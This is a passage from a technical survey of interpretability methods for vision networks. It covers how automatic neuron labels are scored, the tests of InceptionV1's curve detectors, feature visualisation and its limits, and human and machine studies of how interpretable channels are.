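On units near the end of six networks, CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95 and INVERT between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, little better than guessing, although its descriptions had agreed best with people's. This may be partly because MILAN often produces vague phrases, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", that are hard for an image generator to draw. Such a description could be accurate and still get a low score, but it also gives a person little basis for predicting what the unit will do.

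Scores were lower in earlier layers for every method, perhaps partly because low-level patterns are hard to put into words and so hard to turn into a prompt.

### Scores that miss a wrong label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses two simple checks to test 18 ways of scoring labels. The first removes a random half of a concept's correct labels from the data, which makes the concept too narrow. The second doubles the number of labels by assigning the concept to random images, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases.

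A small example shows why many don't. Suppose a channel is active on exactly 100 of 10,000 images, all of them pets, and compare three labels:

| Label | Images with the label | Share of active images it covers | Accuracy | AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50 | 50% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 0.5 |
| Pet | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 200 | 100% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The AUC counts ties as half. Showing people the images that activate a channel most strongly and asking whether a label fits them measures only the share of active images that the label covers, so it can't tell "pet" from "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues call this share "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the channel's activity. It corresponds to precision in the earlier IoU example. Accuracy hardly changes for either wrong label, since most images neither show the concept nor activate the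 channel.

The AUC in the table, which is the kind INVERT and CoSy use, barely distinguishes "dog" from "pet". The 50 pets that aren't dogs activate the channel, but they are far outnumbered by the 9,900 images that don't. The difference shrinks as the concept gets rarer. On real units, removing half of the labels lowered this AUC noticeably in only 53% of cases. The MAD fell in 60%.

Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. They also measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known concepts. Correlation did best (0.88 out of 1), ahead of IoU (0.81) and the kind of AUC used in CoSy (0.76). Correlation probably benefits from using the full range of activations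 instead of reducing them to "on" and "off".

Network Dissection therefore used a sounder score than many of its successors. The ranking test by Oikarinen and colleagues does not justify its cut-off of 0.04 or its fixed 0.5% threshold, though, because they tuned the threshold.

CoSy's weakness is hard to fix by changing the formula, because its generated images show what the label describes, but no one has checked which of the control photographs show it too. Some correct labels are therefore always missing, and scores calculated without them tend to favour labels that are too narrow.

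### A label that improves by trial and error

The methods described so far choose a label once. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise it. The process starts with a list of ten ImageNet categories, five that best match the unit and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model is given the list of labels with their scores and proposes a new label. An image generator then draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on these pictures becomes the new label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the best labels, and the highest-scoring label is chosen.

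For one unit, an early label was "pool table" and the loop's final label was "weightlifting". On average, the best label came from the language model for 25% of units and from the original categories for the rest.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). DnD captions crops of the images that activate a unit most strongly, then has a language model summarise the captions. Zaigrajew and colleagues also calculated the correlation, across ordinary photographs, between a unit's activation and a second model's estimate of how well the label fits each photograph, because AUC and MAD fail the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. The table gives Zaigrajew and colleagues' averages for all six networks, and averages for the four convolutional networks calculated from their results.

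| Method | AUC, all six | AUC, convolutional | Correlation, all six | Correlation, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.041 | 0.058 |

LINE has the best overall result on both measures, but a bug in DnD's software lowered DnD's results on the two transformers. On the convolutional networks, DnD's correlation is slightly higher than LINE's. DnD is clearly ahead on the two trained on Places365, and LINE on the two trained on ImageNet.

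LINE also has an advantage on the AUC because it uses the same image generator to search for labels as CoSy uses to grade them. With a different generator, LINE's AUC fell but stayed above those of the other methods, and its correlation hardly changed.

AUCs from different papers are not comparable. For the same layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Kopf and colleagues reported 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.96 for INVERT, while Zaigrajew and colleagues reported 0.87 and 0.88. The two groups sampled different units, and the gap of 0.08 between their results is as large as many of the differences between methods.

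The correlations are tiny, even for labels with an AUC of 0.95. A correlation of 0.05 means the label's estimated fit accounts for well under 1% of the variation in a unit's activation. Some of this weakness comes from errors in the second model's estimates and from small differences in activation among the many photographs unrelated to the label. Still, a label can pick out images that strongly activate a unit while predicting very little about the unit's response to other images.

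## Testing whether a channel detects what its label says

A label can fit the images that activate a channel most strongly and still describe the rest of its behaviour badly. The curve detectors of InceptionV1, ten channels in the early module mixed3b, have been tested more thoroughly. The OpenAI group that studied them looked most closely at channel 379, the curve channel mentioned earlier that is positive in only about 11% of cases.

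Curves suit this kind of study because a computer can draw them easily and only a few layers separate these channels from the pixels. Researchers also expected to find curve detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that biologists had already discovered them in the visual cortex of animals. People readily see what they expect, so this is a reason for extra care.

### Four claims in one label

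The group distinguished four meanings of "Channel 379 detects curves," and a test that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve itself raises the activation, and not something that tends to appear with curves | The channel responds to clocks but not to a bare arc |
| Generality | Curves of many sizes, colours and brightnesses activate the channel | Only thin black arcs on white work |
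| Purity | Nothing unrelated to curves activates the channel to any important degree | Some of the strong images contain no curve |
| Family | The ten channels detect the same shape in different orientations and together cover all of them | Rotating a curve silences one channel and activates no other |

### Sorting photographs without seeing the activations

The photographs that activate channel 379 most strongly contain curves in its preferred orientation. Many of them show clocks, so the label "clock" would also fit these examples fairly well. Weaker activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Most images with activations near zero show straight lines or no arc. The most negative activations come from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

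To check this pattern, one member of the group sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each image activated the channel. The sample contained the same number of images from each interval of 100 units of activation, so the rare strong activations were well represented. The four categories fell in different ranges of activation, with some overlap.

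The evidence is less clear at natural frequencies, because most positive activations are weak and the labeller noticed no curve in many of the weakly activating images. If every image counts equally, curves seem to be a small part of what the channel responds to. The group also weighted each image by its activation, which gives its contribution to the channel's average (expected) activation. Suppose 100 images without a curve have an activation of 10 each, and ten images with a curve have 150 each. Only 9% of the images have curves, but they contribute 1,500 of the 2,500 units of activation, or 60%. For channel 379, curves and imperfect curves contribute 55%.

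The group attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the channel by mistake. To look for the errors, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to channel 379. The products show which earlier channels raised channel 379's activation and where in the image they did so. When the group turned the products into pictures, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. The curves also raised the activation in the clock photographs.

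The labeller had also begun to see afterimages of curves, which made faint curves hard to judge, so labelling errors are a plausible explanation. But the pictures show what the network's own early line and curve channels respond to, so they would probably look curved even where those channels had responded to noise. Having a second person relabel the doubtful images would have given better evidence.

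### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test the claim that the detectors form a family, the group took photographs that strongly activate one curve detector, rotated them in small steps and recorded every detector's activation at each step. A plot of a channel's activation against a property such as orientation is called a *tuning curve*, a method from neuroscience. Each detector's tuning curve was roughly bell-shaped, and as one detector's activation fell, the next one's rose.

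The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations, so Olah and colleagues slightly overstate the coverage when they conclude that the detectors together span the full 360 degrees. Channels that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill the gaps, and Gorton later found more curve features using sparse autoencoders.

One can't change the radius of a curve in a photograph and leave everything else alone, so the group drew curves by computer, varying radius and orientation separately. Some of these drawings raised a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Because the drawings contain no clocks or other objects, this is strong evidence that the curves themselves cause the activation. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference, as the generality claim requires, and the detectors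 responded to a wide range of radii.

To check whether the detectors respond to any shape with an edge at the right orientation, the group tested them with drawings of corners. A corner produced some activation when either side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the most when the whole corner came closest to the curve's shape. Each step in rounding the corner into an arc raised the maximum activation. Straight edges also activated the detectors a little, within a narrow range of orientations. This fits the label reasonably well if a straight edge counts as a curve with an infinite radius, although that stretches the everyday meaning of "curve".

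### Reading the detector from its weights

All these tests use a limited set of images, so they can miss a pattern that activates the channel but appears in none of those images. The weights apply to every possible image, so they are a useful second source of evidence.

A curve detector in mixed3b receives much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the module before it. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve tangent to the larger curve. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bent the wrong way lowers the later detector's activation. The whole pattern rotates with the later detector's preferred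 orientation.

Olah and colleagues found nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of activation, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. The grids also simplify the real connection, which passes through a 1 × 1 layer with its own ReLU. The researchers ignored that ReLU when they multiplied the two sets of weights together.

The later layers also fit the label, because the channels that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and use the detectors as one would expect.

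If this account of the weights is right, someone should be able to use it to build a curve detector. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by setting around 50,000 weights by hand instead of training them. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes the result as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a short Python program filling in the weights. Edge filters feed line detectors, line detectors feed early curve detectors, and the line and early curve detectors together feed the final curve detectors.

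The handmade detectors responded to drawn curves in about the same way as the trained ones, across a range of radii and orientations. They handled colour and texture less well. The experiment shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves, and most explanations of a channel lack evidence this strong. It is weaker evidence that the trained channels respond only to curves, because a test on drawn curves would not reveal responses to unrelated features.

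### Synthesising an image that activates a channel

The group also used *feature visualisation*, which synthesises an image to activate a chosen channel as strongly as possible. The method starts from random noise and works out how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this hundreds of times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step as

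x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where x is the image, f is the channel's activation and η is the step size. This is the same calculus as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

For the handmade edge filter, each row of weights is −1 0 1, and these numbers are also the gradient for the three pixels under them. Starting from a grey row of 0.5 0.5 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives 0.4 0.5 0.6. After five steps the row is 0 0.5 1, dark on the left and light on the right. The middle pixel doesn't change because its weight is zero. It would also have kept a random starting value, so not everything in a finished visualisation affects the channel.

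In a deep layer, the gradient changes as the image changes, and gradient ascent may stop at an image that no small change can improve, even though a quite different image would activate the channel more strongly. Different starting points can therefore give different results. The bigger problem is that plain gradient ascent tends to produce fine, high-contrast noise that activates the channel strongly but has no recognizable content.

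Researchers deal with this through *regularisation*, adding constraints that favour smoother or more natural images. *SALVE* (2025) uses a typical set of constraints. One penalises extreme pixel values. Another, called total variation, penalises the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is 3 for a row of 0 1 0 1 but only 1 for a row of 0 0 1 1. The method also randomly transforms the image at every step, which removes patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. A common choice is to shift the image by a pixel, rotate it by up to five degrees and rescale it by up to 10%.

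Optimising an image to activate a curve detector produced a curve every time, even with an added term that rewarded varied images. If a channel had two equally strong triggers, the images would probably have shown both. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Clocks in photographs come with curves, but gradient ascent doesn't favour adding a clock's hands or numbers unless they raise the activation.

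Olah gives a second example, channel 409 in mixed4b, whose strongest photographs show dog heads. Judging from the photographs alone, the channel could instead detect snouts, or fur found only on heads. The synthesised image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which makes "dog head" the more likely label.

A visualisation is evidence only about what produces the channel's highest activations. Regularisation also affects how the image looks. Total variation, for example, can make it look smooth whether or not the channel prefers smooth patterns.

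### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualisation has to reflect how a channel responds to photographs. They altered an InceptionV1 so that the visualisations of its output units showed any picture they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 channels of one layer produce nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy. Both manipulations work because synthesised images differ enough from photographs for a network to process the two differently.

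An auditor who receives a network from someone else therefore can't rely on its visualisations. But nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 that contains channel 379, so it matters more here whether ordinary networks have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on output units of an unaltered InceptionV1, where the correct label is known. For ten classes, they compared each layer's activations for visualisations of the class with its activations for photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of two photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a synthesised cat's activations were no more similar to a cat photograph's than a pizza photograph's were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

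This is a serious result for output units. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a visualisation can have odd colours and still show the right object, but differences in the middle layers matter more because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The implications for a curve detector are less clear, because it has only a few layers below it and the test did not cover it. For channel 379, at least, the analysis of photographs through the weights agrees with the synthesised image.

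They also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Suppose two channels both reach their maximum of 100 on the same drawing of a curve and their minimum of 0 on the same blank image, but for a photograph of a cat, one gives 5 and the other 90. Their visualisations are identical, so any prediction of the cat response from them must be badly wrong for at least one channel. Every function in several broad classes, including neural networks, has such a counterpart. For any method of predicting responses from the maximum and minimum, there is a function on which it does no better than always guessing the midpoint of the range. The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a channel most strongly.

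The proof concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues say they do not know how often training produces such misleading pairs. People who see visualisations can predict a channel's responses better than chance, which would be surprising if the pairs were common. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other evidence such as photographs. The case for the curve detectors already meets this standard, since only one of its arguments depends on visualisations.

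### Making the images more natural

Later methods are designed to keep the synthesised image closer to real photographs. One of them, MACO, splits the image into waves, fixes the strength of each wave at the value found in typical photographs and optimises only how the waves line up.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) choose reference photographs, such as the crops that activate a channel most strongly, and record their activations in several earlier layers. Instead of maximising the channel's activation, they adjust the synthetic image until its activations in those layers have a similar distribution. Suppose an eye channel has the values 0 0 0 9 on a real face and 9 9 9 9 on a synthetic image full of eyes. Comparing the sorted lists value by value gives three large mismatches, so the optimisation removes the extra eyes.

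In a test on class images made from a ResNet-50, CLIP correctly classified 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. VITAL's images also did better in a study with 58 participants. But VITAL's use of reference photographs weakens the argument that a synthetic image shows what causes a channel to activate. If the strongest crops for a curve detector mostly show clocks, matching their statistics could put a clock into the image. Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk by weighting each earlier activation by its estimated contribution to the target channel. The synthetic image still depends on the top photographs, so the two are not independent evidence.

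Another approach uses a *diffusion model*, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The method in *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt whose generated image activates the chosen units. This works only as well as words can describe the feature. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave out the prompt and use the activation itself to steer the diffusion model. They aim to draw images with a probability proportional to

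p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how likely the image is under the diffusion model, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the steering. With β = 0.5, for instance, an activation 4 units higher makes an image e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to the other. The aim is a range of plausible images that activate the feature, where ordinary visualisation would look for a single extreme one.

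They tried this on 100 features of a recent convolutional network. Four people rated how clearly the images in each set shared a meaning, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. The new method averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and a prompt-based method 1.95. Four raters is a small sample, and a clear image can still misrepresent what the feature detects. The paper warns that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. A feature that responds to a strange texture could be illustrated by a picture of a familiar object that contains it.

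### What remains doubtful about the curve detectors

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations. The group varied only these two properties, so changes to individual pixels could presumably shift it much more. The label "curve in this orientation" therefore predicts the channel's usual response fairly well, but not its exact response to a particular image.

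The detectors also respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, which their label doesn't mention. Nobody has established the reason for this preference. It might help them detect real curves that have such lines, such as wheels with spokes and clock faces with minute marks, and it might also help with detecting fur. Or it might be a side effect of how the network builds line and curve detectors, since it appears in line detectors too.

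Olah and colleagues accept that a channel could have a second trigger, since their evidence implies only that any such trigger must be rare or weak. Sometimes an apparent second trigger is a sign that the label is wrong. Channel 406 in mixed4a seemed to detect upward curves, but it also responded at two other angles. The photographs showed the rims of cups and pans seen from the side, and the label "tilted circle" covers all three responses.

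The group expected to spend a week on the ten channels but spent months, although they say they understood the basic behaviour at first glance. In 2020, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well (the total presumably includes layers inside the modules). Probably few of those 3,000 received similar scrutiny.

Curves are also unusually easy to test. The ten curve detectors are close to rotated copies of one another, so much of what researchers learn about one applies to the other nine, and a short program can draw any curve they need. Testing a dog-head channel in the same way takes a 3D model of a dog that can be turned to any angle, and that model covers only one breed's ears and fur.

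## How well people can predict what channels respond to

Testing ten curve detectors took months, so nobody can check thousands of channels that way. A quicker method is to show people images that activate a channel and ask them to predict how it will respond to new images.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most later studies use. Participants see nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it least on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants have to pick the one that also activates the channel strongly. This format is called *forced choice*, and guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%.

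The test is deliberately easy. Out of 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the correct answer always ranked between 91st and 110th by activation, and the wrong one was among the bottom 20. The scores therefore measure how well people can tell a channel's two extremes apart, and provide little evidence of how well they can predict its response to the photographs in between.

Ten people who knew convolutional networks took the test for 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time when the example images were photographs and 82% when they were synthesised by feature visualisation. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than chance.

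A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, varied the number of examples. The laypeople did about as well as the experts.

| Examples shown | Photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as examples, because the two images people choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to understand how networks respond to natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs as examples, but synthesised images may still be better at showing what causes a response.

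The channels that people found easy seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. For two of the hardest channels, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with one kind of example, but nine did with the other. This suggests that a low score can result from the examples rather than the channel, although ten answers per channel is a small sample.

### Covering part of a photograph

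Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim about causes directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who has worked out that a channel detects dogs' eyes should know that covering the eyes lowers the activation more than covering the paws.

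People who saw examples chose correctly in 66% to 68% of cases, whether the examples were photographs, synthesised images or a mixture. Synthesised images therefore had no clear advantage over photographs, even in a test about causes. Without examples, people chose correctly in 60% of cases, perhaps because covering the main object usually reduces a channel's response more than covering the background does.

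The 60% matters for interpreting the other scores. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

By this measure, examples improved performance by only 6 to 8 percentage points in the covering test, compared with about 40 for photographs in the original test. People can evidently learn what kind of photograph activates a channel while remaining unsure which part of the photograph is responsible.

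### Larger networks are no easier to interpret

Larger networks might have clearer channels because they have more room to give each feature its own channel. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running the forced-choice test on 767 units from nine models. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, which the paper calls GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. Some had trained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. The researchers collected 133,310 responses from online workers and kept the 76,000 that passed attention checks.

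People scored around 80% for every model when the examples were photographs, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. They did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Photographs helped more than synthesised images for every model on which the researchers compared the two.

They then made the test harder for two of the models, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on images with captions. The examples stayed the same, but people chose between photographs with less extreme activations, such as those at the 99th percentile. That is still a strong response, since only about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs activate the channel more. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised examples it fell almost to chance. Channels that people found easy in the original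 test were not reliably easy in the harder one.

The harder test would be unfair if the strongest activations formed a separate group with a different cause from the rest. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no such group. But even when activations taper off smoothly, a channel can respond to different things at different strengths, as with the ResNet-50 channel that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs. People would fail on that channel because the examples never showed them the dogs. Whatever the reason for failure, nine top photographs are a poor basis for predicting a channel's more ordinary responses.

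### A score without participants

The experiment cost at least $12,000 and covered fewer than a thousand units. Extending it to every unit of hundreds of models would cost more than a billion dollars, so researchers have tried to replace the participants with a computer.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had a program choose whichever of the two photographs looked most like one of the strongly activating examples. The program judged likeness using the features of another trained network. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 but less well in later ones.

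The *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS), which Zimmermann and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a better measure of likeness called DreamSim, tuned on human judgments of which images look alike. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating examples and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. Let q⁺ be the correct photograph and q⁻ the wrong one. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph q and the examples in E, then

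Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

measures how much more q resembles the strong examples than the weak ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and α sets how quickly confidence grows with the difference. The MIS is the average of p over 20 such choices for the same unit.

Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the wrong photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ is 0.3 for the first and −0.1 for the second, a difference of 0.4. With α = 6.25, p is σ(2.5), or about 0.92. (The paper gives α as 0.16. Used as a multiplier of similarities between −1 and 1, this would keep p below 0.66, although some units score 0.99. The example therefore uses the inverse of 0.16.)

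For individual units, the MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 estimated in a simulation. The maximum is below 1 because each human score comes from only about 30 answers and is partly luck. For whole models, averaging over many units removes most of the luck, and the correlation is 0.98.

The researchers also used the MIS to predict how people would perform on units they had not yet seen. From these units, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The high group's MIS averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group's averaged 0.63 and 0.59. The results of 236 new participants were close to these predictions. This is better evidence than the original correlations, because the researchers fixed the predictions before they collected the answers.

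### Seventy million units

Zimmermann and colleagues then calculated the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about equally well in every model, so most of the differences between models came from the worst units. In the models with the widest spread, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5, so their strong and weak examples were almost no help in predicting their responses.

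More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no such trend when people used photographs as examples, but they tested only nine models, which is too few to detect a moderate correlation.

Scores also varied with depth. On average they started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that and dropped again in the last tenth. This fits the earlier evidence only loosely. Channels in the early layers respond to simple edges and colours, which are easy to match by eye, and many later channels respond to recognisable objects, but nobody has explained the whole curve.

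The researchers tracked the MIS while training a ResNet-50 for 100 *epochs*, or passes through the training photographs. The average MIS jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mostly because of the deeper layers, and then declined while accuracy kept rising. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. An early detector might respond to blue, for example, which is a weak clue that a photograph shows a fish. This explanation fits examples from units whose scores fell, but it remains a hypothesis.

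The network scored above chance even before training, when its filters were still random. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, and colour alone is enough to match photographs. A score above 0.5 therefore shows only that a unit's extreme images look different from each other, not that the unit has learned something meaningful.

### Getting the answer by elimination

Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they took the shortcut of choosing the other photograph when one of the two clearly resembled the weakly activating examples, as in the earlier example with corn.

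*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), measured how much this shortcut helps participants. The researchers repeated the test on two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs carry little or no information about what activates a unit, so if participants had relied on the strong examples, their scores should have fallen to 50%. Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

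In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its own, so subtracting the baselines reverses their order.

This reversal is fragile, though. Subtraction ignores the fact that a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. Suppose participants know the answer in a share k of the trials and otherwise do as well as the baseline b. Their score is then k + (1 − k)b, so

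k = (score − b)/(1 − b)

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The baselines are also uncertain by about two points in either direction. The experiment is better evidence that raw scores can't rank models only a few points apart than it is evidence that the transformer is easier to interpret.

It also weakens the finding about scale. If the baselines of the other seven models differ as much as these two do, these differences could hide a modest gain from larger models or datasets, or make it look as if there were one.

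The MIS has the same problem because its formula also uses the weak examples. Suppose both photographs have a similarity of 0.3 to the strong examples, so the strong examples don't help to tell them apart. If the wrong photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the weak examples and the correct one 0.3, their Δ values differ by 0.2, and p is still 0.78 with α = 6.25. Nobody has calculated a corrected MIS for the 835 models, so small differences in their ranking may reflect how distinctive their weakly activating images are.

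### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues propose two tests in which participants see a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and a heat map for each photograph showing where the feature responds. Participants don't choose between images in either test.

The first test measures *localizability*. Participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. The score depends on the heat map's value at that point, compared with the rest of the map. Let p be the share of the map with values no higher than the one at the click, and let m be the same share for the map's average value. The score is

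0.5 · p/m if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A click on the hottest point scores 1, and one on a point of average heat scores 0.5. If a feature responds only in a small area, m might be 0.8, and a click at p = 0.9 would score 0.75. If the feature's response is more spread out, with m = 0.5, a click at the same p would score 0.9.

Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicking does not always average 0.5. When m is 0.8, 80% of random clicks land below the average and score a mean of 0.25, while the other 20% score a mean of 0.75, so the overall mean is 0.35. The formula also doesn't correct for people simply clicking on the main object, which may have helped participants in the covering test.

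The second test measures *semanticity*. Participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP compares the description with crops of the nine photographs to give a *plausibility* score, which is about 0.19 for descriptions of unrelated features. A language model measures *agreement*, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. A plausible description may still be wrong, because CLIP checks it only against the feature's strongest examples.

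The researchers used these tests on six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were *foundation models*, which are meant for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the median for the first three measures, with localizability as a percentage.

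| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four similarly sized foundation models on all three measures of interpretability. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. This suggests that people's confidence is not a reliable measure of how well they understand a feature.

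### What may carry over to convolutional networks

None of these six models is a convolutional network, and the features came from *sparse autoencoders* rather than single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The researchers selected features that mattered for the models' predictions, whereas the earlier studies mostly drew units at random. The numbers in the table therefore don't measure how many channels of ResNet-50 people can interpret.

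The flaw in the forced-choice test also applies to convolutional networks, because Colin and colleagues demonstrated it on one, ResNet-50. Their replacement tests should also work for these networks, whose feature maps already show roughly where a channel responded.

Their explanation of the differences is less certain. Models whose features responded in small, confined areas had higher localizability, but the correlation of 0.91 is based on only six models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for a similar relationship among individual units, mostly in convolutional networks, and found no reliable one. The two results are compatible if confined responses make a feature easier to point to but don't help people recognise it when choosing between whole photographs.

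ImageNet accuracy was not significantly correlated with interpretability in the six transformers. But the correlations were −0.48 for localizability and −0.60 for plausibility, similar to the −0.5 across 835 models. With only six models, correlations this strong could easily arise by chance, so the result does not contradict the larger study.

### What share of channels is interpretable

Forced-choice scores are averages, so people can score 80% by perfectly understanding only 60% of the channels and guessing on the rest. If every ResNet-50 channel were either fully understood or not understood at all, the formula for k would give the share of understood channels as 66% with a baseline of 50%, or 58% with the measured baseline of 60%. Real channels fall between these extremes, so these figures allow only a rough comparison with the shares from earlier studies.

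| What counts as interpretable | Share of channels |
|---|---|
| People can describe the strongest responses (AlexNet, last convolutional layer) | 76% |
| A combination of concepts makes sense for the strongest responses (ResNet-18) | 69% |
| The channel matches one of more than 1,000 labelled concepts (a VGG network) | 62% |
| People can tell the extremes apart, after correction (ResNet-50) | about 58% |
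| The channel responds to related concepts at every level of activation | about 15% |

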